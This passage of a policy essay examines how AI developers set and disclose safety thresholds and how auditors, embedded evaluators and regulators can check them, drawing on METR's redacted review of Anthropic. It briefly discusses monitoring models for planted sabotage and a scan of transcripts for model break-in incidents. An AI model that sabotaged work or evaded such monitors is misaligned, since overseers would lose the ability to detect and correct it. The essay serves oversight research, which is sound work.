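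His November essay extends the proposed duties to training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists its five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with capability. Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that fell short of the standard for its capability level. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that an agency such as CAISI would set the levels and that the essay proposes no values for them.

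The waiting period is the only principle with a figure attached, but it also depends on a missing definition. It applies only to a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, and someone has to decide how large the improvement must be. If the agency set the threshold at a doubling of the score on some test, a company could release a series of models that each improved by 90 per cent and never have to wait. After two such steps, its newest model would score about 3.6 times as high as the original (1.9 × 1.9). To prevent this, the agency would need to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

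Amodei has decent reasons to let an agency set the thresholds. Congress would take months or years to correct a bad threshold, and a company that proposed its own would invite Sacks's accusation. But a law could give the agency a deadline and a default. For example, if the agency had not published its first thresholds within six months, nobody could train a model more capable than the best one already on the market.

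Critics also attacked the plan as too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Under a ban, somebody would still have to determine which systems people can control, preferably before companies build them.

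In California, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should order a dangerous AI model to be stopped. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked state agencies to recommend further safety measures by 16 November, and iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* describes the proposals the companies sent him in October. Anthropic wanted the attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model temporarily if an independent assessment confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI wanted the law to make developers build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. Under Anthropic's plan, a judge would decide case by case what counts as catastrophic risk, much as courts decide what counts as reasonable driving. A shutdown under OpenAI's plan could happen within minutes, but the developer would usually be the first to judge whether there was a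 threat.

### OpenAI's missing number

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and say these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They say the demonstration for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

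They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that really came next, then:

*perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)*

A model that gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. On average, its uncertainty would be equivalent to a choice between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability threshold would be a lower limit on perplexity.

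Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that tends to improve smoothly, and unlike an exam, it does not run out of hard questions. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well overall. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 10, the other, which splits it into 1,250, will have a perplexity of 6.3 (10^(1,000/1,250)). The second model would look much more capable and might cross a threshold that the first did not.

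Companies could fix this by scoring predictions per character on the same passage, provided no model had seen the passage in training. Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. This is harder to fix, and a developer that relied on those techniques would reach the threshold later than an equally capable rival that did not. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which company has to stop first, so no company should make it alone. OpenAI has published its own scores to encourage a common measure, but InfoCom reports that they come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

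Monitorability also needs a number. A company might plant 1,000 attempts at sabotage in a model's work and require its monitors to catch 990 or 999 of them. OpenAI gives no figure, and does not say who would check the result or what would happen to a company that failed. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had asked developers on 22 November to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

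The Institute for Progress came closest to asking the government for a specific danger level. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if slowing AI development becomes necessary, the first step should be to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once companies passed that level, the government would give them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether this would do more good than harm, and warn against a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies, so they want the government to prepare before deciding. Deferring the decision is sensible as long as the preparation includes choosing a measure, since Anthropic needed four revisions to define the same danger for itself.

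### Whose risk is it?

Some details, such as a company's exact weapons scenarios and the patterns its filters look for, should stay inside the company because they would help attackers. Keeping test questions secret also prevents developers from training a model on the answers. Engineers are better placed than a legislature to choose between two ways of monitoring a model, and they need to be able to change that choice within a day.

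Companies sometimes keep more secret than these reasons justify. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from knowing that a model needs stronger safeguards when 10 per cent of novices succeed with its help, or from knowing who decides. A developer can publish the threshold and the decision-maker's name while keeping the laboratory tasks confidential, as long as some outsider can inspect them.

Knowing more about machine learning does not, however, entitle an engineer to decide how much risk other people must bear. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used the model that helped cause it, while the company's owners keep most of the profit from taking the risk.

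Governments have quantified acceptable risk before. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should not raise the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death by more than a thousandth of its existing level. The commission left most of the engineering to plant operators. A similar figure could be used to derive an AI threshold.

Suppose a legislature decides that AI companies together may create no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a catastrophic biological attack. If there are five developers, each gets a fifth of that, or 1 in 500,000. Experts estimate that an amateur will seriously attempt such an attack with a given company's model once a century, and that the model's help would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year (1/100 × 1/10). To stay within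 its share, the company needs safeguards that fail no more than once in 500 attempts.

The legislature chose only the first number. The experts supplied the estimates, and the company can choose any safeguards that are reliable enough. If each company had instead allowed itself a risk of 1 in 100,000, safeguards that failed once in 100 attempts would have been enough, and the total risk would have been five times what the legislature accepted. Someone with authority over all five companies therefore has to set the limit on the total.

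The estimates in a real calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An agency could respond by requiring a wide margin or setting a simpler rule, such as strong safeguards for any model that measurably helps novices. A public limit would still be useful, because a company would have to state which estimates its safety depends on, and critics could challenge each one.

Elected politicians might also choose a weaker limit than a careful company would. The Accord, which sets no limit, is the work of an elected president. So a public limit should be a minimum, and companies should be free to set stricter ones. Amodei wants federal law to leave states the same freedom. Lotz quotes his view that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling".

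A pandemic would spread beyond the country that set the limit. Most of the leading developers are American, so Congress could decide how much risk people in Brazil or India must bear without consulting them. The EU has some influence because companies want to sell there, but smaller countries have little more say than customers do when a company writes its own rules.

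## How can outsiders check terms that are unwritten or unpublished?

People outside the company need some way to check that it respects a threshold, whoever sets it. They can't check a deferred term in the usual way, because the rule hasn't been written yet. A secret term is easier to check, at least in principle, because a reviewer could test compliance if the company gave them access.

Even when a term is missing, outsiders can check whether the company has said which term it is, who will supply it and when. They can also check whether the company followed the process it promised, for example whether it ran the tests and the board met. Once the term appears, they can check whether it is weaker than the principle it fills in. They can also check whether the evidence supports what the company concluded about its models before the term appeared.

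| Method | Has the company declared the gap? | Did the promised process run? | Is the new term at least as strong? | Does the evidence support the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing published versions | Yes | Only where it leaves a public trace | Often | No |
| Compliance review | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| External review of a risk report | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Yes |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Yes, including rules that staff use but never wrote down | Yes | Yes | Yes, where they have time to look |
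| Audits required by law | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Confidential disclosure to a regulator | Yes | Partly | Yes | If the regulator has the experts |
| Reports by protected staff | If someone comes forward | If someone comes forward | If someone comes forward | If someone comes forward |

### What a reader can learn from the documents

The easiest method is to save every version of a framework and compare them. In March 2025, a reader who did this could see that Anthropic had dropped its promise to write warning tests for each level in advance, a change the summary on its website left out. Anthropic's change log and its archive of old Roadmaps help with such comparisons.

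Frameworks that fix principles first and set thresholds later work badly when the principle is vague. Suppose a company promises in 2026 to keep the risk of cyberattacks "acceptable", and a year later sets its threshold at a model that can break into 75 of 100 test networks. Readers cannot prove that this threshold is weaker than the original promise.

What the company did while it had only the principle is a better baseline for judging later rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. A later rule that required safeguards only after proof of a crossing would be weaker than that practice, even if the wording of the principle stayed the same. Outsiders should therefore keep launch announcements and system cards as well as the policies.

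Outsiders can't tell from a company's documents whether it does what it has written, which also limits SaferAI's scores. For example, Anthropic introduced biological-weapons filters with Opus 4 in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had its safeguards ready for the launch, as its policy required, but for eleven months they had a gap that no one could have found by reading the policy. The public learned about it in August 2026 because Anthropic disclosed it in its risk report.

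### Did the company follow its own procedure?

In a third-party compliance review, an independent party assesses whether a company is following its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create a risk of leaks and sometimes embarrass the company. For each practical choice, such as who does the review, what information they see and how much they publish, the paper suggests a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

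Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would not assess whether the results were safe.

Compliance review is narrow but useful. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days late, and outsiders know this only because the company admitted it. A compliance reviewer could have found the dates in the company's records. A reviewer who asked for one day's filter logs from each group of users might also have noticed that the contractors' logs were missing.

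A reviewer cannot test whether a company follows a rule it has not yet written. A report of "no breaches" could therefore describe a company that followed all 40 of its rules, or one that followed 30 and had not yet written the other ten. The reviewer should list the untestable rules separately, then check whether anyone has been assigned to write the missing thresholds, whether that person has produced a draft, and whether the experts the company promised to consult have seen it.

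### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A company can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion, so testing that conclusion requires an external review of the evidence. The most thorough public example is METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

METR studied data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On 5 November, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

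METR had a great deal of information. Its list, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew most about measuring the speed-up. But the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

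In return, Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic let it share its main conclusions freely but, as METR disclosed, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than having a redacted report that appears complete.

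One discrepancy shows why it helps for somebody to read both versions. In the public risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up in its research as significant but smaller than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out this doubt, which was what readers most needed because the company's threshold was roughly a factor of two. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

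METR also found it hard to interpret the surveys and interviews in which Anthropic's staff reported large benefits from AI. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. They used much weaker tools than Anthropic's staff do now, so the trial is weak evidence of the current speed-up, but it supports METR's caution by showing how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. METR was also cautious about its own analysis. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

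METR had already questioned Anthropic's staff survey methods in the spring, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, but accepted the claim on other evidence, some of it not public. METR (2026) published the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report accordingly. A review can thus improve the document it examines, as long as readers can see what changed.

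In November, METR could accept that the July models posed a low risk and still think they had plausibly crossed the threshold, because the threshold is an early warning. A model can speed up research a great deal without being able to run it. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement published by ETV Bharat, summarized METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. That is a reason to think the danger was still some way off in July, but it is less reassuring about the following year because METR found nothing to stop the acceleration from continuing.

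METR's staff did not all agree. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but said her colleagues did the investigation, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

METR's verdict counts for more with people who cannot see the evidence because METR contradicted Anthropic on an awkward point while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But other researchers can't repeat the analysis, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company for the rest of the evidence.

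Most external reviews are much more limited than this one. In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the same August report. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Such a review can't discover facts that the company left out, though it can find gaps in an argument.

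### Evaluators with a company laptop

An evaluator who works inside a company can start from whatever looks odd, whereas an external reviewer usually starts from the company's argument. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six members have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

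Embedding an evaluator in the company is the best available way to check unwritten terms. A company that has published no threshold may still use one, because its staff have to decide somehow whether a model needs more safeguards, and they may have in mind a score that they have never put in a policy. An embedded evaluator can ask what that score is and notice if it changes in the week before a launch.

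Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. While gathering transcripts to send to METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its earlier scan for break-ins had missed, containing a fourth case, from January 2026, besides the three it had already disclosed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that followed, in which the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

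Those numbers also show why reading transcripts at random would not work. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, an evaluator who read a million of the 481 million would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Evaluators have to rely on automated searches, and here the company's own model did part of the searching. Evaluators could test these searches by planting a few hundred fake incidents in the transcripts and counting how many are found.

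Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to argue that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks, he says, get whole teams of examiners who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and wants their number to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was delighted that a company had offered this kind of access at all.

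After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned an inquiry into its own supervision, which found that its bank examiners had also become too deferential to the banks where they worked. More staff would not solve this problem, because people who share an office with those they judge, and depend on their goodwill for information, find it hard to keep asking unwelcome questions. Rotating examiners helps, but each newcomer needs months to learn how the company works.

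### Who pays, who publishes and who gets in

Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR meets a stricter financial standard, since it relies on donations and takes no fees from AI companies. It does accept model access and free usage, which it needs for its research. A company therefore can't cut METR's funding after a harsh review, but it could stop answering METR's questions.

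Other evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a multi-year partnership with it in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A damaging finding could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales, though this doesn't make its findings wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000, it earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for providing Enron with other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many of those services to companies they audit.

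The right to publish matters as much as money. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. There, Anthropic has given up its right to block publication and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of material was cut and whether it agreed with the cuts.

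The November assessment began under older terms. It is unclear how much of the missing evidence would have been kept under the new terms, because facts about what speeds up research could overlap with architectural details.

A right to block publication distorts the record even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of seven, so a true rate of 60 per cent looks like 86 per cent, even though every published review is honest. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did not use it. The reviewers reported that the company made no redactions and that its feedback led only to minor changes. Even if readers believe this, they can't tell from it whether other reviews were blocked.

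The company also decides which reviewers to admit, so it can avoid unfavorable findings by not inviting likely critics. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request reviews and approve reviewers takes part of that choice away from management, but the Trust had not used it for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic did include Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. That review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent in any of these senses, and the assessment is partly about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

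### What should stay secret

Besides details that would help attackers, Anthropic keeps back information for commercial reasons, including details of its computing power and training.

McCandlish defended the November redactions on both safety and commercial grounds. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a sound argument for redacting techniques, but a weaker one for redacting conclusions. A rival learns nothing about how to speed up research from reading that Anthropic thinks it may have exceeded a factor of two. Readers mainly learn how close the company believes it is to its own threshold.

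When a company needs to redact a document, a reviewer can compare the two versions and report whether the cuts mislead. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR worked from the full version, described the redactions, and said the report generally represented its evidence clearly. The comparison is most useful if it comes out at the same time as the report. For the August report, readers waited 83 days to learn that the private wording was less certain.

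A company can also commit to a secret threshold by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. The company writes the threshold in the file and adds a long random number, which prevents outsiders from finding the threshold by trying every score from 0 to 100 until one matches. Changing a single digit of the file would produce a different hash, so an evaluator who later sees the file can confirm that the company has not altered it since publishing the hash. The threshold may still be far too lenient, so somebody has to read the file to judge it.

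### When the company has no choice

All the arrangements so far depend on the company's consent, which a company is most likely to withdraw when it has something to hide. A law can remove that option. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, for example, requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits.

A compulsory audit, like a voluntary compliance review, will find no breach of a term the developer never wrote if it only checks the developer against its own framework. To cover deferred terms, the law has to let the auditor report on what is missing, and preferably on whether the company's reasons for leaving it out are still true. The auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the developer picks it and can replace it each year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no auditor's income depended on the company it examined.

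Developers can also show unpublished terms to a regulator in confidence. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice already have to show the AI Office their unredacted frameworks. A regulator with the full text can tell whether a threshold is secret or missing, and can compare successive versions of an unpublished term. But the public learns only whether the regulator acts. If it doesn't act, the threshold could be good, or nobody may have read it. It would help to publish a short statement confirming that a threshold exists for each risk, with the date the company last changed it and whether the change made it stricter.

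Employees may know about a problem before any auditor does. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In a statement thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the companies' culture. Outsiders cannot verify his judgment from documents, and his view may be unrepresentative. But he had to turn the company's evidence into public claims, so his judgment helps investigators decide where to look.

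Whistleblower laws are poorly suited to deferred terms. California's SB 53, for instance, covers certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger. An employee might know that the company has postponed its cyber threshold three times and that nobody is working on it. But the company may have broken no rule, and the danger may not be specific enough to qualify. Lawmakers could protect reports that a company has abandoned a promised term or misled the public about its progress. They could also let employees take these reports directly to an outside evaluator.

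### One clause, four checks

In version 3.0 of its policy, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic said it would "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. This is a real example of a deferred term. It commits the company to a direction but doesn't set a date, define "comprehensive" or name a reviewer. The table applies the four checks to this term as of November 2026.

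| Check | What public documents show | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company declared the gap? | Partly. "Work towards" concedes that the practice does not exist yet, but there is no deadline | Whether staff have a target date, and who is responsible |
| Did the promised process run? | Partly. METR reviewed the section on automated research in February's report, and that section and the one on misalignment in August's | Whether other reviewers did work that Anthropic has not let them publish |
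| Is the new term at least as strong? | Yes, so far. The Trust gained a power to request reviews in April, and METR can now publish without approval | Whether Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad review |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Readers have METR's verdicts and a minority of the key evidence on automated research | Nearly everything else |

Outsiders can check more than the vague wording suggests. The public reviews of the August report, for example, were not yet comprehensive in any ordinary sense of the word. The titles of METR's two reviews show that neither covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters. SecureBio may have examined that section, but as a lowest-tier evaluator it would have needed permission to say so.

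The dates are public too. Anthropic released the report on 14 August. The reviews followed 67 and 83 days later, before the next report was due, but by then the models they covered were more than three months old.

Outsiders cannot call Anthropic late, because a company is working towards a practice whether it has obtained three reviews in nine months or has obtained none and only held some meetings about it. Anthropic could fix most of this problem with one sentence.

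> *[Invented wording]* Starting with the first risk report of 2027, reviewers approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust will assess every section of each report and publish their findings within 60 days. Anthropic will list any section that no reviewer has covered.

Anyone could then use public documents to check the coverage and the dates, which would leave the embedded evaluators more time for the evidence only they can see.
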